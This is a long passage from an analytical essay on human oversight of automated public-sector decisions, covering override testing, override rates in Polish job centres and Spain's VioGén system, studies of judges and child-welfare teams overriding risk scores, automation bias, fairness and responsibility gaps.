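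Interventions also have drawbacks, including damage from mistaken ones. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, simulated three city services with and without an override and reported both the benefits and the drawbacks. In a community centre, the software turned the heating down at 20:00 although older visitors stayed until 22:00. Overriding it removed two hours of discomfort and used an extra 77 kilowatt-hours. At traffic lights, the median wait for pedestrians fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the average delay for vehicles rose by 6.0 seconds. During a power shortage, the override left the total cut in supply at 76.5 megawatt-hours but reduced the part that fell on customers with medical or accessibility needs from 49.7 to 14.2 megawatt-hours.

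An agency could usefully copy this format. But the simulations involved no human overseers, so they estimate what an override can achieve if somebody uses it at the right moment, not how often people would do so. Mushkani also proposes limiting how long a stop may last, which would limit the harm from a mistaken one. The maximum is four hours for a duty engineer, 72 hours for a municipal controller and 30 days for a civic board.

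### Testing the overseers

The test for human control depends on how oversight is meant to reduce harm. According to Gaube and colleagues, oversight can do so in three increasingly demanding ways. In a handover, people take over when the system fails. In error detection, they find faulty outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, people and the system together do better than either would alone.

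An agency can measure handover with a drill. It turns the system off on an ordinary morning, times how long staff take to start deciding claims by hand, and checks how many of the first day's decisions are right. If staff know the date in advance, the result will overstate how well they can take over. Mushkani recommends regular drills after launch and shadow trials before it. In a shadow trial, the software runs without acting on anything, so people can check their alarms and dashboards safely.

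The agency can test error detection by mixing invented claims into the caseworkers' queue, some wrongly stopped and some rightly stopped, and counting how many of each kind the caseworkers reverse. Without the rightly stopped claims, a team that reversed everything would get full marks. The test also needs enough claims to give a precise estimate. If a team catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of H is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. With 120 out of 200, it narrows to between 53% and 67%.

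Another weakness of planted errors is that somebody has to think of them. If nobody knows that the software reads monthly pay as weekly pay, no test claim will contain that fault. Caseworkers may also be more alert during a test in which half the stops are wrong than in a normal month, when one in fifty is.

To measure synergy, the agency could send a random half of the stops to the team, let the other half stand, investigate both halves thoroughly and count the errors in each. A third group, decided by people who never see the system's output, would show whether people and the system together also do better than people alone. Leaving some claimants without a review is hard to justify if the agency already has good reason to think that reviews help them. The agency could instead let the team review every stop, then compare the team's final decisions with the system's logged outputs.

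It also helps to record the caseworker's judgment before she sees the system's output. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a high risk score can act as an anchor and make people more aware of whatever fits it. If the caseworker correctly judges a claim eligible and then switches to the system's wrong answer, the agency has a direct record of what may be automation bias. Among all cases in which she was right at first and the system was wrong, the share in which she switches is more informative than her override rate.

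Audits of authority and workload require fewer resources than any of these experiments. An auditor can try an override to see whether the output changes. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for powers that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. They also suspect that overseers who have to file a report after each override will sometimes leave a bad output alone, so the auditor should compare the paperwork required to accept an output with that required to override it. Auditors should also ask overseers how much influence they feel they have. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with a simulated drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. People can misjudge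 their own influence, but auditors should investigate further if everyone on a team feels powerless.

The workload audit compares the time needed for careful checks with the time available. If a careful check takes half an hour, 800 stops need 400 hours. If the agency allows the team 100 hours, each stop gets seven and a half minutes. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. An audit can show that a team has too little time to do the job, but not that a team with enough time is doing it well.

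### When nobody knows the right answer

The calculation for the three teams assumes that the agency knows which 400 stops are wrong. In practice, it learns about errors from investigations, complaints and appeals, which give a skewed sample. Suppose the agency has established that 240 of Team A's reversals were right, but learns about the other 160 wrong stops only if claimants appeal, and 40 do. It would conclude that the team caught 240 of 280 wrong stops, or 86%, when the true share is 240 of 400, or 60%. Making appeals harder would raise the estimate further, because the agency would learn about fewer of the errors the team missed.

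The problem is worse when the decision prevents the outcome from being observed. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. If the police protect a woman because software rates her at high risk and no attack follows, either the rating was too high or the protection worked, and the record looks the same in both cases. The missing evidence can also discourage judges from overriding a high score, because a judge who releases a high-scoring defendant will hear about it if he reoffends, while a judge who overrides a low score and detains someone harmless can't be proved wrong in that way.

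Three methods can partly solve this problem. The agency can thoroughly investigate a random sample of claims, including some that the team reversed, some it left stopped, and some the system paid without review. Where cases reach officials more or less by chance, researchers can compare outcomes for similar people under strict and lenient officials. For questions such as how much help a family needs, an independent panel can judge the case again, although the panel may also be wrong.

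Measuring how well an overseer corrects unfair outputs is even harder. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that definitions of fairness conflict, so there is no single standard for judging the overseer's decisions. The agency would have to choose a definition before the test, because if it chose afterwards, it could probably find one that made its overseers look good.

### Published criteria

Several groups of researchers have published criteria for good human control, but most don't specify how much of each quality is enough. Sterz and colleagues, who proposed the four requirements of causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They call an overseer effective if she is effective enough for her context, but they don't say how much that is. Their list is most useful for diagnosing problems. They match 16 factors to the four requirements.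 Time pressure, for example, threatens causal power and epistemic access, while exhaustion threatens epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An agency whose team did badly on planted errors could work through the factors to find out why.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, look at the whole arrangement of people and software. They propose four properties:

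1. The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations within which it ought to operate. The idea extends a concept from automated driving, where engineers specify the roads and weather that a car can handle, to cover where a system should be used as well as where it can be. A benefits agency might decide that software should never stop the payments of someone in hospital, however well it predicts fraud there.
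2. The people and the software have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of the situation. If "income" means this month's pay to the caseworker and an annual average to the software, they don't.
3. A person's responsibility is in proportion to her ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect what the software does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

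An auditor could measure some of these properties, for example by finding the share of claims that the software handled outside its domain, or the share of stops for which the agency can name a person who knew she was accountable. The paper itself presents the properties as guidance for designers and illustrates them with automated vehicles and hiring software.

The car industry has gone furthest in quantifying control. Under the safety standard ISO 26262, engineers estimate for each dangerous malfunction whether drivers, or other people on the road, could avoid harm by reacting in time. Class C0 is for malfunctions that are controllable in general. In class C1 at least 99% of drivers could usually avoid harm, in C2 at least 90%, and in C3 fewer than 90%. The class, the severity of the possible injury and how often the dangerous situation arises together determine how strict the safety engineering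 must be. A component with a possible C3 malfunction can still be used, but the manufacturer may have to work much harder to make that malfunction rare.

Showing that a system belongs in a high controllability class takes many trials. If 20 out of 20 test drivers avoid the crash, the true share could still be as low as about 86%, at 95% confidence. Engineers would need 29 successes in a row to support a claim of 90%, and 299 to support 99%. Team A, which reverses 60% of wrong stops, would fall well within C3 if the classes applied to it. The comparison is loose because the standard measures the share of drivers who manage an emergency, while H measures the share of errors that a team corrects. Still, an agency could borrow the principle that the weaker its overseers' control is, the fewer errors the system should be allowed to make.

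Newer tools are still at an early stage. Gaube and colleagues tried the documentation template on systems for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, but it doesn't produce a score. Faas and colleagues gave the tutors four rounds of questionnaires about how stimulating, manageable and autonomous the oversight work was. The researchers considered eight people too few for statistical tests and relied mainly on workshops and meetings.

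### Override rates in Poland and Spain

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the software gave up to 8 points for each answer to 24 questions, and more points meant that a person was supposedly less employable. A score above 22 and up to 59 put a person in the second profile, which offered the widest range of support. A higher score put them in the third, which in practice offered very little. Staff could reject the result, but early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that they did so in just under 1% of cases. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts the share below 4%.

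If one profile in ten was wrong, an override rate of 1% means that staff overrode at most a tenth of the wrong ones. But nobody knows how many were wrong, and it is not clear what a right profile would have been. The ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile, without any statistical analysis of what they needed.

The low override rate also does not show that staff trusted the software. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. Staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned an override. The national average also hides large differences between offices. In many areas they treated the computer's result as final, while elsewhere they treated it as one part of a broader assessment.

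Some staff also changed results without overriding the system. The 2022 study found "invisible discretionary practices" of working around it, and the scoring rules show how easy this could be. Staff asked many of the questions aloud and chose the closest answer from a list. The software added 4 points if someone's main reason for registering was to get health insurance, but none if it was to receive job offers. For a person with 61 points, choosing "job offers" instead of "health insurance" would lower the total to 57 and move her from the third profile to the second, while the log would show that the caseworker had agreed with the computer. An override rate can therefore understate how much control people exercise, as well as overstate how much good that control does.

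Spain's VioGén is a police system that estimates the risk of further violence to women who have reported a partner or former partner. It has been in use since 2007 and had handled 600,000 cases by January 2020, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. In an outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, Eticas found that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases and concluded that an algorithm in effect decides on a woman's protection.

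That may be true, but the 95% is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because officers who checked every case carefully would also keep nearly all the scores if nearly all of them were right. As in Poland, the figure does limit how many wrong scores officers could have corrected. If a tenth of all scores were wrong, officers corrected at most half of the wrong ones.

Saying more would require data on how the women fared at each risk level, both when an officer changed the level and when no officer did. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the Spanish government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm. The 95% figure is also out of date, because police have used a new version, VioGén-2, since October 2024. Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and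 Democratic Memory (2025) announced a new protocol for it from July 2025.

Madrid's regional government, the Comunidad de Madrid, has since called for a review of how VioGén-2 rates risk. It says three of the last four women killed in the region had a low-risk rating. These deaths are a strong reason to investigate, but four cases selected because they ended in a killing can't provide an error rate. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues argue that no algorithm could be expected to prevent every such murder, and that VioGén seems to work reasonably well. To learn whether officers add anything to the algorithm, the ministry could start by publishing how many low ratings officers raised, how quickly protection followed, and what happened to the women whose ratings they didn't change.

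## Do human overrides make decisions more accurate or fairer?

The most common argument for human control over automated decisions is that it prevents bad ones. It has three premises:

1. Automated systems make errors and treat some people unfairly.
2. People with the power to override can recognise the cases in which this happens.
3. They will use the power mostly in those cases.

If all three premises are true, human control makes decisions more accurate and fairer. Hardly anyone disputes the first. The other two are claims about how officials behave, and Green, in the paper on oversight policies, doubts that people can do what such policies require. Researchers have tested these claims on social workers, judges, immigration officers and bank staff, and the results vary widely by setting.

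To test whether human overrides improve decisions, researchers have to compare people who can override a system with the same system deciding alone. This is difficult because few agencies ever let a system decide alone. A benefits agency might find that its caseworkers decide better with software than without it. That would be a reason to buy the software, but not yet a reason to let caseworkers override it, because they might do better still by always accepting its output. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, finds substantial gaps in knowledge about how judges respond to AI advice and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

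### How good the overrides have to be

Team A, the best of the three review teams in the invented agency, reversed 60% of the wrong stops and 20% of the right ones. Half of the 800 stops were wrong, so the team fixed 240 errors and introduced 80, a net reduction of 160. Suppose the agency then buys better software that also stops 800 claims but gets only 80 of them wrong. If the team is still as good at telling wrong stops from right ones and reverses the same shares of each, it will fix 48 wrong stops but undo 144 right ones, adding 96 errors overall.

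With w, H and F as before (the share of outputs that are wrong, and the shares of wrong and right outputs that overseers reverse), overrides reduce the number of errors only if

w × H > (1 − w) × F

Overrides reduce errors when H is larger than F if half the outputs are wrong, but H must be more than nine times F if only a tenth are wrong. Team A could adapt by intervening less. Under the bell-curve model from signal detection theory, however, a team with its sensitivity could at best reverse about ten of the 800 stops, six of them correctly, leaving two fewer errors than if it had reversed none.

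The calculation changes if a wrong stop does more harm than a wrong payment. If it does more than three times as much harm, Team A's old habits would be worth keeping even with the better software. Without a weighting like this, the third premise gets harder to satisfy as systems improve, and a study of people correcting a poor system provides little evidence about how the same people would oversee a good one.

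### Social workers and risk scores

The newest trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), followed 4,752 child protection referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records for a random share of the referrals. With the score, they arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others, and fewer reports of maltreatment followed. The trial compared decisions made with and without the score, so it doesn't show whether the children would have done better or worse if supervisors had always followed it.

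*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in an American county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. They choose about 30%. In the trial, which had a sample of 4,681, teams could consult a risk score for some families but not for others. The tool that produces the score works much like Allegheny County's, uses the same scale from 1 to 20, and draws on past child welfare records. Teams were free to ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions for which they had it.

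Access to the score reduced children's later hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. The teams achieved this by changing which families they investigated among those with similar scores, not by investigating more families overall or more of the high-scoring ones.

The trial had no group in which the score alone decided whom to investigate, partly because the law requires some investigations regardless of predicted risk. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They used the recorded outcomes where the teams and the ranking agreed. They assumed that children whom a team investigated but the ranking would have left out would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the algorithm. For children whom only the ranking would have selected, they tried a range of possible benefits from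 a visit. Even under these generous assumptions, the algorithm alone did no better than the teams with the tool. The teams did slightly better for realistic benefits, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence that the overrides did no harm is stronger than the evidence that they helped.

A more direct test comes from the children who scored 20, the highest possible score, but whom the teams chose not to investigate. On an index of later harm built from hospital records, these children were almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had not seen the score, but only about 0.1 above when it had. Teams that saw the score therefore mostly overrode it for children who turned out to be all right. This is what the third premise predicts, although the subgroup is small and the difference is on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

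An accident in Allegheny County let researchers test the second premise. After the county introduced its screening tool in August 2016, a fault made some database queries return zeros, so hotline staff saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff saw and what they did. Their data cover 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool was introduced.

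Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for about 15% of the rest, so the staff's suspicions were mostly sound.

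Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. There the software labelled a case a "mandatory" investigation, and a hotline worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. Staff dropped 43% of the cases that had this label only because of the fault. They dropped 34% of all labelled cases, so they must have dropped less than 34% of the correctly labelled ones. Staff therefore had a limited ability to tell wrong labels from correct ones.

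This test favoured human overseers. The fault corrupted the data going into the score, but staff could still look up the correct data in another system and had heard the caller. They had also learnt the job before the tool existed. Even a correctly calculated score can mislead about a particular child. The study is good evidence that people can catch bad input data, but weaker evidence that they can predict better than a model that is working as designed. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports in a 2024 research summary that its supervisors can still override the tool's defaults and regularly do.

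*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an unusual trial in which software took over a decision from people entirely. Analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency received lists of cases drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. The on-time completion rate was 5 percentage points lower for analysts with the algorithm's lists, apparently because managers knew things about the work or the analysts that helped them match the two. However, assigning files in an office differs greatly from deciding whether to visit a family, and the trial tested the removal of discretion, not the use of an override.

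### Judges and risk scores

The evidence on judges is more discouraging. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions from October 2016 to March 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The city's tool adds up points for facts such as age and previous arrests, and recommends release or detention. Judges may override it for any reason, and did so in about 12% of cases where it recommended release and over half of those where it recommended detention.

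Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the benchmark is how much misconduct there would be if the 80% with the lowest scores were released. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before trial. This comparison neither rewards nor penalizes judges just for being more lenient than the tool. Because the court assigns cases more or less at random, the researchers could use the records of stricter and more lenient judges to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

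On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by overriding at random. The remaining 10% beat the tool on both accuracy and fairness. These judges overrode the tool about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so their override rates would not have identified them.

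In Dane County, Wisconsin, the comparison came out the other way. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from a randomised trial with 1,891 first-arrest cases, all before one judge. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses age and nine facts about criminal history and leads to a recommendation for or against cash bail. The judge often disagreed with it:

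| Recommendation | Judge disagreed without seeing it | Judge disagreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Release without cash bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it slightly more often but did not make the decisions more accurate. Following it automatically would have led to worse decisions, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results, although models have improved much since the researchers first reported this in 2024.

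The Dane County judge improved on the tool's recommendations, while most judges in the other city made decisions worse, even though they all overrode harsh and lenient recommendations at nearly the same rates. The benchmark may explain part of the difference. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with the tool's unadjusted recommendations, which were for cash bail in 36% of cases. Only about 25% of all defendants were arrested for a new crime, and 5% for a violent one. If fewer than half of the people with a harsh recommendation would have reoffended, releasing some of them at random would reduce the number of errors. The judge may have been good at recognising safe defendants, or may only have offset a threshold that was too strict. In the second case, the county could get the same benefit by correcting the threshold.

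Whether to prefer the judge also depends on how much weight one gives each kind of error. In a 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge is clearly preferable on missed court dates if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. On violent crime, the judge is preferable even if an unnecessary cash bail is only 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail would not get a clear answer from these data.

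### People and AI in the laboratory

Laboratory studies can include a group in which the AI decides alone, so they avoid most of this guesswork. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The published version, which MIT Sloan summarises, covers 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than both where people were already better than the AI, and worse than the AI where the AI was better. The combination also did better at creating content than at choosing between options, which is what most public decisions involve.

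Combinations of people and AI usually still beat people working alone, so the finding is not a reason to deny officials AI tools. It is evidence against the idea that adding a person with a veto reliably improves a good system. The experiments tested AI systems that are now old, often with participants who had no stake in the outcome. As AI systems overtake people on more tasks, more decisions will be of the kind where adding a person lowered accuracy in the experiments.

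*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) offers a more hopeful interpretation of the same experiments. In many of them, participants never found out whether a decision had turned out well, so they couldn't learn when to distrust the AI. Whether overrides help may therefore depend partly on feedback. Many public officials don't get this feedback, including judges, who never learn how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

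### Why people override the wrong cases

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough independent checking, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the overseer misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In an error of commission, the overseer acts on a wrong flag despite evidence against it. Studies of pilots and clinicians have found more automation bias under time pressure and in complex tasks, and less when people expect to answer for their decisions. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that in safety-critical work, bad predictions can make experts perform worse than they would without AI.

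American immigration officers use a tool that recommends whether to detain people, and in June 2017 it was changed so that it no longer recommended release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often after the change, even though the tool made many more of them. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided on release, which cancelled out some of the officers' overrides. Automation bias may explain only part of this, because officers may have obeyed the change as an instruction from above rather than trusted the tool's predictions.

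In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching something that rarely goes wrong, and they gradually lose the skill to take over because they no longer practise it. The failures they must handle are also the ones too difficult or unusual for the machine. On this view, the most reliable systems can require the most training for their overseers.

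Early evidence from medicine suggests that people who work with AI may get worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. But it gives some reason to doubt that the success in Allegheny County will last. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who never learned to screen calls without the tool will notice a wrong score as readily.

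People can also distrust a system too much. After seeing an algorithm make a mistake, many stop using it even when they know that it predicts better than they do. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this "algorithm aversion" has mostly appeared in forecasting, while automation bias has mostly appeared in diagnosis and in cockpits. Someone who looks hard enough may find the correct diagnosis, but no one can know in advance whether a defendant will return to court. Every forecaster therefore makes visible mistakes, and an overseer who abandons the algorithm after each one will replace its predictions with less accurate ones.

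Distrust is also often selective. The weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial, even though that case had no bearing on the defendant in front of them. They also gave too much weight to weak predictors, such as an out-of-state address.

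Some of what looks like trust or distrust in an algorithm is self-protection. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared otherwise similar bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the official advice has less to fear than one who went against it.

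The best reason to expect good overrides is that people have information the model doesn't. The child protection teams had the new allegation, whereas the score used only the family's history. When teams had the score, their notes referred to siblings and custody more often, and used words such as "new" and "prior" more often. Grimon and Mills think the tool saved the teams from piecing together old records, so the teams could concentrate on what had changed. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated referrals, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

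The bail judges all had information that the tool lacked, but for the weaker judges it mostly added noise. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the weaker ones attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones focused far more on mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances.

### Do overrides make decisions fairer?

An override could make treatment fairer even if it did not improve overall accuracy, for example by removing errors that fall mainly on one group. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done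 timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had performed well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" AI, which used neither trait. Gaudeul and colleagues told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these users followed it just as readily as the others followed the fair AI, and their choices shifted against women and Italians. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because participants could still override its recommendations, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

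These professionals had a warning and a free choice, so they could probably recognise the problem but may not have wanted to act on it. They were paid for picking good performers, and the generic AI was the more accurate of the two by the researchers' figures (92% against 85% in the banking version, though without a separate test set). In later interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of what was fair. So the third premise can fail even when the second is true, because an overseer who sees a discriminatory output may have her own reasons to let it stand.

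Earlier experiments found a similar problem in criminal justice. In 2019, Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict defendants' behaviour with the help of a risk score. Even after seeing the score, participants predicted less accurately than it did, and they could not judge its accuracy or their own. They also used it unevenly, which raised their predictions of risk for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. Albright found something comparable in judges' real bail decisions. In a 2023 version of the paper, Albright reports that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' account of an early draft, this happened because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely and because judges overrode low and moderate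 scores more often when the defendant was Black.

Departing from a risk score can be justified. In a study first circulated in 2019, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found no robust evidence that using risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia reduced reoffending, partly because judges kept giving shorter sentences to young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk. Those judges were making errors if the only aim of a sentence is to prevent crime, but many people think that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same act, and the law lets a sentencing judge consider that. Because the score measures only one of the things that matter in sentencing, its accuracy can't settle whether the judges were right.

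In child welfare, staff have sometimes made less unequal decisions than an algorithmic tool would have made alone. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions in Allegheny County. The gap between the shares of Black and white children under investigation was 9 percentage points, but would have been 20 if staff had followed the tool alone. Workers said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. A smaller gap isn't automatically fairer, because it could mean leaving some Black children in danger. The study's findings on accuracy were more mixed.

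Grimon and Mills used hospital records to check for that danger. In their trial, teams without the score investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than other children, even though many of the Black children had a low score. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, with no detectable increase in harm. For Hispanic and low-income children, people corrected the algorithm, which on its own would have selected significantly more of them for investigation than teams did without the score. There was no sign that the extra visits would have protected them better. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so the result for them is fragile. Still, the trial suggests that people and an algorithm can correct each other when their biases differ. There was much less correction in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where many participants had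 no objection to what the AI preferred.

### Justice in the individual case

The computer scientist Reuben Binns defends human judgment on different grounds in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*. Individual justice, as Binns understands it, requires assessing each case on its own merits rather than generalising from other cases. A statistical model can't do this. It groups a person with everyone who shares her recorded characteristics, and adding characteristics only makes the group smaller. Suppose a claimant misses a deadline because she was looking after her dying father. If the software has no field for that, it will treat her like everyone else who missed the deadline. A caseworker can hear the explanation and decide that it matters, even if no one who wrote the rules had thought of it.

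People generalise too. A bail judge who detains a defendant because he reminds her of somebody who reoffended is not assessing him on his own merits, and her generalisation is worse than the tool's because it rests on one vivid case. Discretion also makes decisions inconsistent. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, about 60 judges worked in shifts, and a defendant's chance of release depended partly on which judge was on duty. Two people whose cases were alike in every relevant respect could get different decisions, which is a separate injustice that agencies often hope to reduce by automating.

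Binns can answer that consistency is valuable only if the decision-maker treats the right things as alike. Treating the claimant with the dying father like someone who forgot the deadline is consistent but unfair. This argument seems right to me, but it supports a narrower power than general discretion.

The caseworker needs to be able to consider facts that the software leaves out, but she doesn't need to reweigh the facts it already includes, because that is where a model is most likely to do better than she can. Even this limited power carries a risk, since race was among the facts that the bail tool left out and the weaker judges took into account.

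### Where overrides helped

Overrides did best where people had relevant information that the system lacked, and knew the system lacked it. The agency in Grimon and Mills's trial deliberately created this situation by keeping the current allegation out of the model, partly to remind staff that their own diligence still mattered. The pattern fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that combining people with AI works better where the person alone outperforms the AI. The bail judges were in a much weaker position because they usually decided before the hearing, from the same report that contained the score, and the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes.

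It also helped if a person could see the error. A hotline worker can look up a family's history and see that the score must have left it out, just as a caseworker with a payslip can see that the software has treated a month's pay as a week's. It is much harder to tell whether a claimant whose papers are in order is lying. An agency might therefore expect more from overrides that correct facts than from those that replace one forecast with another.

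The child protection teams also discussed each family as a group. Larger teams improved equality more on some measures, although team size was not randomly assigned. In Allegheny County, a worker who wanted to drop a case with the mandatory label had to persuade a supervisor. This requirement might have discouraged good overrides as well as bad ones, but staff still dropped about a third of the labelled cases. A second reviewer can also enforce the system's mistakes, as the immigration supervisors did.

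Differences between overseers may matter as much as the setting. If a tenth of judges improve on the tool's decisions and the rest make them worse, a rule that gives everyone the same discretion will suit only some of them. Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the best judges and, where that fails, constraining the worst. An agency could let caseworkers with a good record override freely and ask the others to get a second opinion first. It would need enough cases with known outcomes to tell skill from luck, and it would have to keep checking as the software changed. This approach is harder to apply to judges, because a court that withdrew discretion from some of them would interfere with their independence.

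Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers this guidance, a way to record their reasons for each override, and data on their own performance and biases. These proposals came from interviews and workshops, and the experiment didn't test them. A fairly cheap trial could test them by giving the guidance and feedback to half of an agency's caseworkers and comparing the stops that each half reverses.

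## Human control and moral responsibility

Suppose a trial found that an agency's caseworkers fixed exactly as many errors as they caused. Some people would still want a person in control of the software. When it wrongly stops somebody's rent money, they think, a human being should have to answer for it. Their argument has three premises:

1. An agency owes the people it harms someone who can answer for the decision.
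2. A person can answer for an outcome only if she had enough control over it.
3. Some automated systems leave nobody with that much control.

If all three are true, it is wrong to use such a system unless people regain control of it.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) distinguishes several meanings of responsibility for a decision. In its example, a panel finds Herbert, an executive, responsible for rejecting a job applicant because of her ethnicity. The panel might mean that Herbert deserves blame, that he must explain the decision, or that the decision shows what kind of person he is. In another version, Herbert relies on an accredited hiring system and has no way of knowing that it is biased against Black women. Some philosophers argue that he is then not to blame, because he couldn't have known what he was really doing. His company could still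 require him to explain why he relied on the system.

### How a responsibility gap could arise

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, because nobody had enough control over it. Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with ordinary objects such as candles. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible, because he knew what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. With a complicated machine, the manufacturer uses an operating manual to tell the operator what the machine will do, and so transfers control of it, and therefore responsibility, to the operator.

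Machines that learn while in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias describes lifts in an office building that learn traffic patterns by trial and error. They leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory. It also couldn't have ruled out such errors, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

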